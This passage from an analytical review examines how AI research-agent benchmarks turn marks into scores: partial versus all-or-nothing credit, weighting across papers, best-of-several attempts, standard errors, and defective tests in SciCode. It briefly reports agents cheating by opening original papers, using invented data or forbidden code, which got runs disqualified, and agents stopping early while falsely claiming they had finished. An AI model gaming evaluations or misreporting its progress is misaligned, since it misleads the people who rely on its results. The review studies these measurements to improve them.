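| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| OpenHands, Amazon Nova Pro | 18.2% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 26.2% | 9.3% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
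| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 6.8% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.4% | 20.6% | 25.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IterativeAgent, Amazon Nova Pro | 0.1% | 10.0% | 18.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In their abstract, Kon and colleagues report scores of 20–35% on separate aspects but 0.5% for complete experiments that run. Their table supports both figures, but the 20–35% range describes only the best score in each column. Those best scores come from three different combinations of agent and model, and none of the seven combinations reached 20% on all four aspects. The 0.5% is just two experiments, out of the 420 o3-mini tasks on which Kon and colleagues checked whether the code ran. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.4% is one experiment out of 235.

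For the tasks with an execution check, Kon and colleagues also added the conditions one at a time and averaged the scores over the agents. They first screened the agents' logs for cheating, such as opening the original paper or using made-up data. With only this check, the average score was 20.6%. It fell to 3.7% when they also required a correct design and conclusion, to 0.4% when they added a correct implementation, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. Execution seems to matter least only because it was added last, when few experiments were still passing.

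Kon and colleagues argue that requiring several conditions to be met together gives more stable scores. Agents can write a plausible conclusion without doing an experiment, and code can run without testing the right thing. For example, OpenHands with Nova Pro produced code that ran in 26.8% of the tasks checked, but none of its submissions had a correct implementation that also ran. Requiring both is better than rewarding either one alone. The claim about stability is weaker, because scores close to zero have little room to vary. The 0.5% score for o3-mini, from two successes in 420 attempts, has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, more than half the score.

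The separate aspects are still needed to compare agents, because five of the seven combinations have strict scores of zero. Kon and colleagues therefore recommend keeping partial scores. The two measures are also comparable only if they cover the same tasks. On reinforcement learning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strict score rises from 2.0% to 3.0% when the code also has to run. An extra condition cannot add successes, but it may have been applied to fewer tasks, and the figures match one success in 51 tasks and one in 33.

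#### Strict and relaxed scores for consulting work

Asthana and colleagues used a condition that cancels the score for a whole response. In addition to the pass/fail checks, former consultants graded each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, precision and format. If $V$ is the percentage of checks passed and $\bar r$ is the average grade on the five criteria, the relaxed score is

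$$\text{relaxed score} = 0.5\,V + 0.5 \times \frac{\bar r}{3} \times 100$$

The strict score is the same, except that a response graded 0 on any criterion scores 0 overall.

| Agent | Strict score | Relaxed score | Responses with at least one 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | 61.4 | 61.5 | 7 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 52.6 | 57.2 | 21 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 29 of 70 |

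The ranking is the same, but o3's lead over Claude shrinks from 22.9 points under the strict rule to 11.3 under the relaxed one. About half of the lead therefore comes from the strict rule, which gives no credit to a response with even one 0.

The rule barely affects o3's score because its seven failed responses had earned almost no points anyway. o3 received seven zeros on each of the five criteria, so the same seven responses must have received 0 on everything. This even pattern looks more like a few complete failures than the "conservative" way of failing that Asthana and colleagues see in it. Claude's 29 affected responses would have averaged 28 points each under the relaxed rule. Many had some value but also a serious fault, most often invented or badly misstated data.

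Cancelling the whole score can be reasonable for invented data, since a client may act on a report without checking every figure. In one task, a single miscalculated revenue figure would lead a company to commit about €4.5 billion on a faulty basis. It is less clear that poor formatting should cancel the score. A response that passes every check and gets top grades except for a 0 on format scores 90 under the relaxed rule and 0 under the strict rule. A mediocre response that passes half the checks and gets a 1 on every criterion scores about 42 under both. The strict rule therefore ranks the mediocre response higher, although reformatting the other one might take only minutes.

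Asthana and colleagues also define a pass: a response must have no zeros, an average grade of at least 2.5 and at least 80% of the checks passed. o3 passes 15.7% of tasks (11 responses), and Claude and Gemini each pass 12.9% (nine responses), a difference too small to show that o3 is better. The ban on zeros does not change these pass rates, because every response with a zero also failed one of the other two conditions, but the same ban lowers Claude's average score by 11.7 points.

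The cut-off for the average grade does matter. Of the 210 responses, 29 were acceptable, but 42 would have passed if Asthana and colleagues had kept the 80% requirement for the checks and required a grade of at least 2 on every criterion instead of an average of 2.5. They recommend continuous scores for research and the pass rate for deciding whether an agent is ready for professional use. That division is sensible if a pass identifies work that a client could use.

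### Choosing a rule

An average is justified when one part of the work can substitute for another, or at least has value without it. If a paper reports three unrelated experiments, an agent that reproduces two of them has done something useful. An average can also show how much work is left for a person to finish, as long as the weights reflect the effort needed. It is a poor guide to whether the result is reliable, because an excellent literature review raises the average without fixing a faulty experiment.

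A pass mark makes sense when there is a minimum standard of useful work and improvements beyond it matter less. The best evidence for where to set the mark would come from experts who use the agents' work without seeing its score and say whether it was good enough. The evaluator could then find the score that best separates usable work from the rest. Without such evidence, a pass mark of 70% is hard to defend against one of 80%, and Qiushi Engine's results show that the choice can change a headline score by 30 points.

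All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate when every step must hold for the conclusion to be valid. An experiment needs the right data, working code and a fair comparison, and getting two of these right does not make up for getting the third wrong. AstaBench's rubrics seem to suit this rule because human annotators checked that each criterion was necessary for a valid test of the hypothesis. However, some criteria are more necessary than others, and all-or-nothing scoring ignores the difference. Under this rule, one of Qiushi Engine's near-complete tasks fails because it lacked a standard baseline, which could undermine the whole comparison. Another fails because it lacked a measurement of computational efficiency, although its main finding could easily be sound without it.

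Many research projects call for a combination of rules, because the steps within an experiment depend on one another while separate experiments can have value on their own. An evaluator could require every criterion within an experiment and then average over experiments. In the invented image-classifier rubric, the submission completed the setup branch but neither the main experiment nor the ablation. It would score 20% under this combined rule, compared with 49% under the ordinary average and 0 under the all-criteria test. If the new method had beaten the standard one, the submission would have completed the main experiment and scored 80%. The evaluator would still have to decide whether setup deserves credit by itself, since a prepared dataset is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the method works.

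The most informative rule also depends on how good the agents are. Strict scoring could not separate most agents on EXP-Bench because nearly all scored zero. On AstaBench, by contrast, Qiushi Engine's average score leaves room for only 18 points of improvement, while its completion rate leaves room for 90. Evaluators who publish a score for every task, as Li and colleagues did, let readers apply whichever rule fits their purpose.

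## Averaging across papers, tasks and repeated runs

Evaluators usually compute a headline score by averaging over repeated runs of each task and then over tasks. PaperBench's 13.2% for o1 with BasicAgent is the average of 60 scores, from three runs on each of 20 papers. Starace and colleagues publish all 60, so readers can aggregate them differently.

### Equal papers or equal leaves

The physics paper has 1,963 of PaperBench's 8,316 leaves. It counts for 5% of the per-task average but would count for 24% of an average pooled over all leaves. If an agent gained 10 points on that paper alone, the per-task average would rise by 0.5 points and the pooled average by 2.4.

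The two averages differ when an agent does better or worse on tasks with long rubrics. If $n$ is a task's number of criteria, $s$ is its score and bars mark averages over tasks, then

$$\text{pooled average} = \bar{s} + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(n, s)}{\bar{n}}$$

For the agent that met all 10 criteria of one task and none of the 90 criteria of another, the covariance between rubric length and task score is −20 and the mean rubric length is 50. The pooled average is therefore 0.5 − 20/50 = 0.1, or 10%. On AstaBench's hard tasks, where rubric lengths vary much less, Qiushi Engine's two averages were almost equal (81.6% and 82.1%).

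An exact pooled average for PaperBench would require the mark on every leaf. Weighting each paper's published score by its leaf count approximates this average. The approximation keeps the weights within each tree, but papers with more leaves count for more.

| Agent | Papers count equally | Papers weighted by leaf count |
|---|---|---|
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 19.8% | 21.7% |
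| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6% | 4.2% |

For the stronger agents, this choice matters far less than the weighting of requirement types. It changes o1's BasicAgent score by about 1 point and Sonnet's by 2, while weighting code, execution and results equally would lower those scores by about 5 and 8 points.

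The weaker agents' scores are more sensitive to whether papers or leaves count equally, because these agents earn much of their credit on a few papers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.4% on a paper with only 92 leaves. That paper contributes 1.8 of the agent's 6.0 points when papers count equally, but only 0.4 points when leaves count equally. For o3-mini, more than half of the leaf-weighted score comes from the physics paper. Weighting by leaves also changes the order of the bottom three agents, although their leaf-weighted scores are too close to rank.

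Equal weighting suits PaperBench better, because leaf counts depend heavily on how finely the writers divided each paper. It also makes fuller use of the 20 papers. A standard measure of how many equally weighted papers an unequal weighting is worth is

$$P_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum n\right)^2}{\sum n^2}$$

With PaperBench's leaf counts, a pooled average would be roughly as sensitive to the peculiarities of individual papers as an equally weighted average over about nine papers.

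Sonnet's score in the table is 19.8%, the mean of its 20 published paper scores, but Starace and colleagues report 21.0%, including in the ICML proceedings abstract. Leaving out one run would not explain the difference, because Sonnet's three runs average 18.2%, 21.7% and 19.6%, and no two of them average 21.0%. The two figures may come from different gradings of the same work. Sonnet scores higher than o1 in BasicAgent with either figure, but the 1.2-point difference is slightly larger than the effect of leaf weighting on o1's score.

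### Several best scores from one study

Different summaries of PaperBench give different scores for the best agent:

| Best score | Agent | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 21.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BasicAgent, 12 hours, 20 papers |
| 24.4% | o1 | IterativeAgent, 12 hours, 20 papers |
| 26.0% | o1 | IterativeAgent, 36 hours, 20 papers |
| 26.6% | o1 | The three papers with a complete human baseline |

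The paper's conference page gives two different scores for the best agent. The abstract lists Sonnet as the best agent tested, with 21.0%, while the summary for general readers reports 27% for the best agent and 41% for human experts. The 27% is o1's 26.6% rounded up. It is the right score to compare with the human experts' score because both cover the same three papers, but a reader could easily mistake it for the result on the whole benchmark.

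Sonnet scores highest only with BasicAgent, where most other models stopped early, often claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they could not solve. IterativeAgent prevented this but also changed the prompts. Starace and colleagues suspect that Sonnet might beat o1's IterativeAgent score if BasicAgent were changed only to prevent early stopping. They did not test this, so their results do not establish which model is better at the task.

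The time limit also affects the comparison with humans. Starace and colleagues graded o1's work at several points during a 36-hour run and compared it with work by PhDs on four papers. o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the PhDs overtook it after 24 hours. If the limit had been a few hours, they would have reported that o1 outperformed the PhDs.

#### Which papers later reports used

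OpenAI's later PaperBench scores cover different sets of papers. The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes the 20-paper benchmark and names no subset. It reports 24% for o4-mini, 23% for o1 and 18% for o3, all without web browsing. By August 2025, OpenAI was using ten papers for GPT-5, each requiring less than 10 GB of external data. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex keeps this subset and labels it "Paperbench-10" in the section heading. The label helps readers identify the subset, because the description below it still mentions 20 papers and 8,316 gradable tasks.

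OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 does not include PaperBench in its reference list. The card's self-improvement results for GPT-5.4 mini come from two other tests.

A ten-paper score can differ a lot from a 20-paper score. With IterativeAgent, o1 averaged 32.8% on its ten best papers and 16.1% on the other ten. OpenAI chose its subset by data size, so such an extreme split is unlikely. But o1's average on ten randomly chosen papers would still typically differ from its full score by about 2.4 points. For three random papers, the typical difference is nearly 6 points, so the closeness of o1's 26.6% and 26.0% is partly luck.

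Anyone who runs the benchmark independently also needs to check the settings. By default, the Inspect Evals version runs 23 papers, including three development papers meant for testing the software. Users can choose to run only the 20 in the published results.

### The best of several attempts

An average over runs estimates the score of a single attempt. The best score from several attempts is higher, and the difference grows with the number of attempts and with how much their scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three attempts averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight averages 1.42.

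PaperBench's human score of 41.4% is the best of three attempts on each paper, while the agents' scores are averages. The published runs show how much the same selection would help the agents:

| Agent | Average of three runs | Best of three on each paper |
|---|---|---|
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 19.8% | 25.3% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 18.8% |

Using the best attempt instead of the average adds between 5 and 6 points. If it added as much for o1 on the three papers used for the human comparison, the humans' lead would shrink from about 15 points to 9 or 10. About a third of the original lead would then have come from comparing the humans' best attempts with o1's average.

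Averaging the human attempts would not give a clean comparison either, because they did not all have the same amount of time. Starace and colleagues graded all three attempts at each paper after a week and let only the best one continue, for up to three more weeks. This was a sensible way to spend money if the aim was to show what an expert can achieve, which is how they describe the score. The score does not measure how well a typical PhD would do.

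*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025) compared humans and agents more evenly on research engineering problems. Humans scored twice as high as the best agent when each had 32 hours in total, spread over separate attempts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that the human result for 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts. One person working for 32 uninterrupted hours could score higher or lower.

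Selecting the best run is also more realistic in RE-Bench, because most tasks come with a scoring function that agents can use while they work, so an agent can try several solutions and submit the one with the highest score. In PaperBench, neither the humans nor the agents saw the rubric, so a user with three replications of a paper would have to pick the best one without it.

#### MLE-bench's medal rates

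MLE-bench, another OpenAI benchmark, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its predictions would have won one on the original leaderboard. The paper reports that o1-preview, working for up to 24 hours with an agent program called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts per competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions.

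Both percentages describe the same agent. The first is usually called pass@1 and the second pass@8. If the agent had the same independent 16.9% chance on every attempt, its pass@8 rate would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.169)^8 = 77\%$$

The actual rate is less than half of that, because the medals were concentrated in some of the competitions. At a 16.9% success rate, eight attempts yield an average of 1.35 medals per competition. The agent won medals in only 34.1% of competitions, so it averaged about four medals in eight attempts in those. Both rates are needed to see that the agent could win a medal about half the time in a third of the competitions and almost never in the rest.

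These scores also depend on which competitions are included. The highest medal rate in OpenAI's GPT-5 card, which uses 30 of the 75 competitions, is 9%, for ChatGPT agent. That is lower than the score for o1-preview, an older system, but the competitions and agent software both differ, so the two scores don't show which system is better. The card also defines its measure as "pass@1 or pass@n", so a reader has to check how many attempts each result allowed.

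### Disqualified and missing runs

In PaperBench, a simple monitor searches each agent's logs for forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code, and flags any match for human review. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs and gave each a score of 0. Six were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o.

Leaving out the disqualified runs, which count as zero, would raise each of the three agents' published averages by no more than about 0.2 points, because these agents usually scored close to zero. Counting them as zero would matter more for a strong agent. With three runs on each of 20 papers, disqualifying a run that would have earned 60% lowers the headline score by 1 point.

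Scoring a disqualified run as zero is reasonable when the agent had been told about the rule it broke. If evaluators left the run out, an agent could raise its average by cheating on the papers it found hardest and getting caught. A zero is less useful as a measure of ability, since the agent might have done well without cheating, so evaluators should also report the number of disqualified runs. If only the best of three attempts counts, the zero doesn't affect the score unless the other two attempts also score zero.

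When one of Gemini's three runs on a paper failed because of an infrastructure problem, Starace and colleagues averaged the other two. This is fair, because the agent did not cause the failure.

Gemini's published headline score of 3.2% matches the average of its first two runs, but all three runs average about 4.5%. Including the third run moves Gemini from below GPT-4o's 4.1% to slightly above it.

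### Uncertainty over runs and over papers

The same agent can get very different scores on the same paper. With the IterativeAgent scaffold, o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three runs on a paper about estimating the parameters of a simulation. Starace and colleagues recommend several runs for this reason, and they report a standard error with each headline score.

The reported score for o1 in BasicAgent is 13.2 ± 0.3. The standard error describes how much the average would vary if o1 attempted the same 20 papers again, and it looks too small. The three complete runs average 15.0%, 11.5% and 13.3%, which gives a standard error of about 1.0. Part of the difference may come from the formula. The per-paper tables divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs instead of by one less, which makes the standard error 18% too small with three runs. But even that formula gives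 0.8 for o1.

An error over runs is appropriate for asking whether an agent's score on these 20 papers would change in a repeat test. Most readers want to know how well the agent replicates papers in general, and that also depends on which papers the evaluators happened to choose. For that question, the papers are the sample. If $s_{\text{papers}}$ is the standard deviation of the paper scores and $P$ is the number of papers, then

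$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s_{\text{papers}}}{\sqrt{P}}$$

The standard deviation of o1's 20 paper scores is 7.7 points, so the standard error of their mean is $7.7/\sqrt{20}$, or 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 10% to 17%. The standard error includes variation between runs, because each paper's score is an average of only three runs.

#### Why thousands of leaves do not help much

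Leaves in the same PaperBench paper tend to pass or fail together, so having 8,316 leaves does not make up for having only 20 papers. If the leaves were independent and equally weighted, o1's score would have a standard error of only about 0.4 points.

A clustered standard error accounts for related observations by treating each group of them, called a cluster, as one unit of evidence. When every paper counts equally, the formula above does this, with each paper as a cluster. It gives a standard error of 1.7 points, the same as about 390 independent marks would give, which is fewer than one mark for every 20 leaves. More leaves can make each paper's score more precise, but they cannot show how the agent would do on a different paper.

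#### More runs or more papers

The published scores also allow an estimate of how much the error would fall with more runs or more papers. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation of an agent's true averages on different papers, $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between runs on one paper, and $R$ the number of runs per paper. Then

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_r^2/R}{P}}$$

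For o1 in BasicAgent, $\sigma_p$ is about 6.4 points and $\sigma_r$ about 7.3.

| Papers | Runs per paper | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.4 points |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 1.2 points |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 1.3 points |

With 20 papers, the error cannot fall below 1.4 points, however many times the runs are repeated. Spreading the same 60 runs over 60 papers would give a smaller error, but someone would have to write 40 more rubrics, each taking tens of hours of expert work. A group that only uses the benchmark can add runs much more easily than papers.

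The papers are not a random sample, although all these errors are calculated as if they were. Starace and colleagues excluded purely theoretical papers and those that needed several machines, closed models or new human data. They then contacted authors until 20 had agreed to help, 42 in all. The 1.7-point error therefore applies at most to similar papers, and the error for machine learning research as a whole is unknown.

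#### Comparing agents on the same papers

Agents that attempt the same papers are easier to compare than their separate standard errors suggest, because a paper that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each paper and calculate the standard error of the average difference. With BasicAgent, Sonnet leads o1 by an average of 6.6 points in the per-paper tables, with a standard error of 2.0. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 2.6. Sonnet scored higher on 15 of the 20 papers, so its lead in this set-up is unlikely to depend on which papers Starace and colleagues chose.

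The one-point difference between o4-mini and o1 in OpenAI's April 2025 card is much weaker evidence. If those scores varied from paper to paper as much as the ones for Sonnet and o1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

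## Comparing the rubric score with a strict outcome check

Partial credit and a strict check can give very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59% on one leaderboard for SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and 26% on another. The first figure is the share of small steps it got right, and the second is the share of whole problems it solved.

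*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 problems from scientists' own research in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each problem is divided into subproblems, and for each subproblem the model writes a Python function that must pass numerical tests. A problem counts as solved only if all its subproblems pass. The test set has 65 problems with 288 subproblems in total, and the subproblem rate is the share of those 288 that pass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the subproblems but only 4.6% of the problems (three of 65). When the prompt included scientific background from experts, the rates rose to 35.4% and 12.3%.

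Leaderboards differ in whether they publish the subproblem rate or the whole-problem rate. SciCode's *Leaderboard* gives both for models from 2024 and ranks them by whole problems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies only the subproblem rate, and Epoch AI, a research group, republishes those scores. Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode* counts whole problems. Princeton University's page, *SciCode*, does not define its "accuracy", but nearly all its scores are multiples of 1/65, so it must count whole problems too.

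| Leaderboard | What it counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Subproblems | Claude Fable 5, 60% |
| Berkeley Lab, February 2026 | Whole problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.2% |
| Princeton's *SciCode*, models from 2025 | Whole problems | o3 and o4-mini, 9.2% |
| SciCode's own, models from 2024 | Both | o1-preview, 28.5% of subproblems and 7.7% of problems |

A model can solve few whole problems without having trouble combining steps. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an independent 26% chance on every subproblem, it would solve about 0.3% of problems of average length (4.4 subproblems). The expected rate across all problems is higher, because short problems are much easier to complete. It would solve 1.8% of problems with three subproblems and 26% of those with one. At least half of SciCode's 80 problems have three subproblems or fewer, so if the test set is similar, the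 overall prediction is at least 0.9%. Ten one-step problems would be enough to raise it to 4%. Sonnet's three solved problems therefore do not establish whether its successful subproblems were concentrated in some problems or spread at random.

A gap between the two scores can have four causes, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause of the gap | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Two formulas turn the same marks into different numbers | Calculate both scores from one set of marks |
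| The strict check rejects correct work | Correct the check and regrade the same work |
| Steps that work separately fail together | Give the agent correct earlier steps and test the later ones again |
| The check tests too little | Ask experts to review work that passed |

### One set of marks, two formulas

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for 20 combinations of a model and an agent program. Its benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 research tasks that people find straightforward but agents often get wrong. Researchers wrote the tasks by hand, with about six tests each. An agent passes a task only if it passes every test. The table shows five of the 20 combinations.

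| Agent program and model | Tests passed | Tasks passed | Gap | Tests passed in failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 68.3% | 21.4 | 65.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 52.4% | 30.4 | 61.6% |
| Hermes Agent, Qwen-3.6-Plus | 80.5% | 61.4% | 19.1 | 55.7% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi K2.6 | 76.9% | 56.4% | 20.5 | 51.9% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Next-80B | 75.8% | 39.9% | 35.9 | 61.3% |

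Over all 20 combinations, the gap runs from 19.1 to 35.9 points. (Wang and colleagues give 21.7 as the minimum in their text, but their own table has smaller gaps.) Its size follows from simple arithmetic. A passed task contributes full marks to both scores, so the whole difference comes from partial credit on failed tasks. If $s$ is the share of tasks passed and $f$ is the average partial credit on the others, then

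$$\text{partial-credit score} - \text{pass rate} = (1-s)\,f$$

For Claude Opus 4.7 in the first row, this gives 0.317 × 65.5, or about 21 points. For Qwen3-Next-80B, it gives 0.601 × 61.3, or about 37 points. These results differ slightly from the published gaps because the share of tests passed is pooled across all tests.

The formula also explains why weaker agents tend to have larger gaps. Qwen3-Next-80B fails 60% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 only 32%, so Qwen3-Next-80B has more failed tasks on which to earn partial credit. In Wang and colleagues' own figures, Claude Opus 4.7 earned more partial credit on its failed tasks than almost any other model, which contradicts their explanation that a strong agent either solves a task completely or "misses cleanly". Weaker agents do not always have larger gaps, however. Kimi K2.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent passed relatively few tests and still had one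 of the smallest gaps.

Partial credit makes the agents look more alike, but it separates them at least as well as the strict score does, relative to the standard error of each. The shares of tests passed span 17 points, and the shares of tasks passed span 28. With 82 tasks, a pass rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error of the partial-credit score is perhaps 2 to 3 points, because a failed task still earns some credit.

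The strict score also does not show how close an agent came to passing. Agents passed 52–66% of the tests on tasks they failed. With about six tests per task, that is two or three failed tests on average, so many of the failures were not near misses, although Wang and colleagues describe them as tripping on a single test.

Whether a near miss deserves credit depends on what the agent missed. In one AARRI-Bench task, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, in which every result ends in the same decimal digits. Claude Opus 4.7 in Hermes Agent found many smaller flaws and came close to what the tests required, but it overlooked the fabrication. Such a review earns partial credit for the smaller findings, but a journal editor would have little use for it without the main one. Only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, of all the model and agent combinations, noticed the repeated digits.

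Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) shows a more extreme gap between partial-credit scores and pass rates. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% partial credit and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the standard on any task, so every pass rate was zero.

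People graded the work, so a badly written automatic test cannot explain the zero pass rate. The models also had faults that matter for research, as they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. But the zero pass rate depends on how high Epoch AI set the standard. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so a lower pass mark would have given the same work a pass rate above zero.

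### Checks that reject correct work

By mid-2026, the best models no longer differed much in their SciCode scores. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) noted in *SciCode-Verified* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The models might have reached the limit of their ability, or the benchmark might have been marking correct answers wrong.

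An expert worked through each of the 65 test problems again, and a second expert rechecked every correction. The review found 263 defects, of which 192 could cause a correct solution to fail. Those 192 affected 54% of the subproblems but 91% of the whole problems, because one faulty test is enough to fail a whole problem. Hu and colleagues dropped one problem because its instructions did not determine a single answer.

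Most of the defects were hard to spot without knowing the science. One problem required a standard matrix factorisation in which the last column can have either sign. The instructions did not specify a sign, but the test accepted only one. Another test required agreement to a relative precision of $10^{-15}$, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can guarantee. A third depended on one particular sequence of random numbers. In a fourth case, the reference answer had a sign error.

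A correct solution can still pass despite a defect, since the model may happen to choose the convention that the test expects. The best models scored about 60% even though more than half of the subproblems had such a defect. To measure the effect of the defects, Hu and colleagues used the corrected tests to regrade the code that models had written for the original benchmark. They also had the models write new code from the corrected instructions. Each cell below shows the share of subproblems solved, followed by the share of whole problems solved.

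| Model | Original benchmark | Same code, corrected tests | New code, corrected instructions and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% / 20.3% | 69.7% / 39.1% | 95.1% / 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% / 17.2% | 68.3% / 37.5% | 97.2% / 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% / 25.0% | 61.0% / 31.3% | 92.3% / 78.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% / 15.6% | 58.5% / 29.7% | 84.3% / 70.3% |

The middle column is the strongest evidence because only the grading changed. With the same code, GPT-5.5 went from 13 solved problems to 25, so the original check had missed almost half of the problems the model had solved. The true effect may be larger, because some corrections changed the inputs or outputs that a function must have, and old code then failed for that reason alone.

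The larger rise in the last column is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues argue that they added only what a well-posed problem needs. That is convincing for a missing sign convention, which even a highly skilled model could not reliably guess. But the models also made fresh attempts, and some of the clearer instructions may have helped them with the science. Hu and colleagues did not run the tests that would separate these effects.

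All the reviewers were also on the team that made the corrections. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gives limited outside support. It describes an automatic auditor that flagged possible faults in SciCode solutions that had passed. A sample of 20 flags included contradictions in the benchmark's instructions and tests too weak to tell different outputs apart. The study did not establish which flags pointed to real defects.

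Even with those doubts, the original scores were a poor guide to what models could do in 2026. Across the 12 models that Hu and colleagues tested, the share of whole problems solved rose from 9–27% on the original benchmark to 69–92% on the corrected one. GPT-5.5's gap between subproblem and whole-problem rates shrank from 35 points to less than 5. The ranking by whole problems solved also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first to sixth.

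The remaining gap depends partly on how the failed subproblems are spread across problems. On the corrected benchmark, GPT-5.5 failed 14 subproblems in six problems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash failed eight, each in a different problem. Gemini therefore leads on subproblems and GPT-5.5 on whole problems. Each model was run only once and they differ by only two whole problems, so either lead is weak evidence of which model is better.

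Correct code can also fail for reasons unrelated to the answer. Hu and colleagues graded every solution in two software environments and accepted a pass in either. One environment lacked a plotting library that the benchmark's own code for problem 80 imports, so every step of that problem failed there regardless of what the model wrote. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised its time limit for SciCode from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct code had been failing. It removed SciCode from its main index the following month.

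### Steps that fail together

A gap between the two scores can also reflect a real failure by the agent. It may write steps that work separately but do not produce a correct result together, as in Hong and colleagues' tests, where some files could not import one another.

SciCode allows a direct test for this problem. The evaluator can let the model build on its own earlier code or replace that code with the scientists' solutions. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the model gets the first wrong but would solve the other four given correct earlier code. With the scientists' code for the earlier steps, it scores 80% on subproblems. With its own code, the first error could make every later step fail, for a score of 0. The difference between the two subproblem scores measures how much the model loses when each step depends on its own earlier code.

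The model fails the whole problem in both cases, so the gap between partial credit and the strict score is 80 points with the scientists' code and 0 with its own. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that an agent combines steps well, because errors carried from one step to the next may already have lowered the partial-credit score. Tian and colleagues used the models' own code for their main results, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 26.0% for partial credit and 4.6% on the strict check.

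Hu and colleagues ran five newer models with and without the expert-written background, on a version of the benchmark whose faulty tests had been corrected. The table shows the three models whose failures they then examined.

| Model | With background | Without background | Gap with background | Gap without background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.1% / 90.6% | 82.6% / 65.6% | 4.5 | 17.0 |
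| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.2% / 87.5% | 80.5% / 51.6% | 9.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% / 78.1% | 81.9% / 57.8% | 14.2 | 24.1 |

For these three models, the gap grew by 10 to 19 points without the background. Some of this growth was inevitable, because all-or-nothing scoring magnifies any fall in the subproblem rate when that rate is this high. To find out what went wrong, Hu and colleagues examined 31 subproblems that at least two of the three models solved with the background but failed without it, and traced later failures back to the step where they began.

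In one problem, about tiny particles held in place by light, the models had to derive an equation for the energy of the system before they could simulate it. Each made a different mistake in the derivation. GPT-5.5 left out one effect of the forces between particles, Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the optical trap, and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted that stiffness twice. In another problem, the instructions specified an unusual form of an equation, but the models replaced it with the textbook version. The strict score is right to count both cases as failures, because a scientist could not use the final result however good the rest of the code was.

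Even the whole-problem rate covers only part of research. As Zhang and colleagues point out, SciCode's experts had already divided each problem into steps, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can plan the work.

### Checks that test too little

A strict check can also give too high a score. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compares automatic tests with human review of the same software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. Without seeing the developers' tests, the agent wrote code that passed all of them in 38% of runs.

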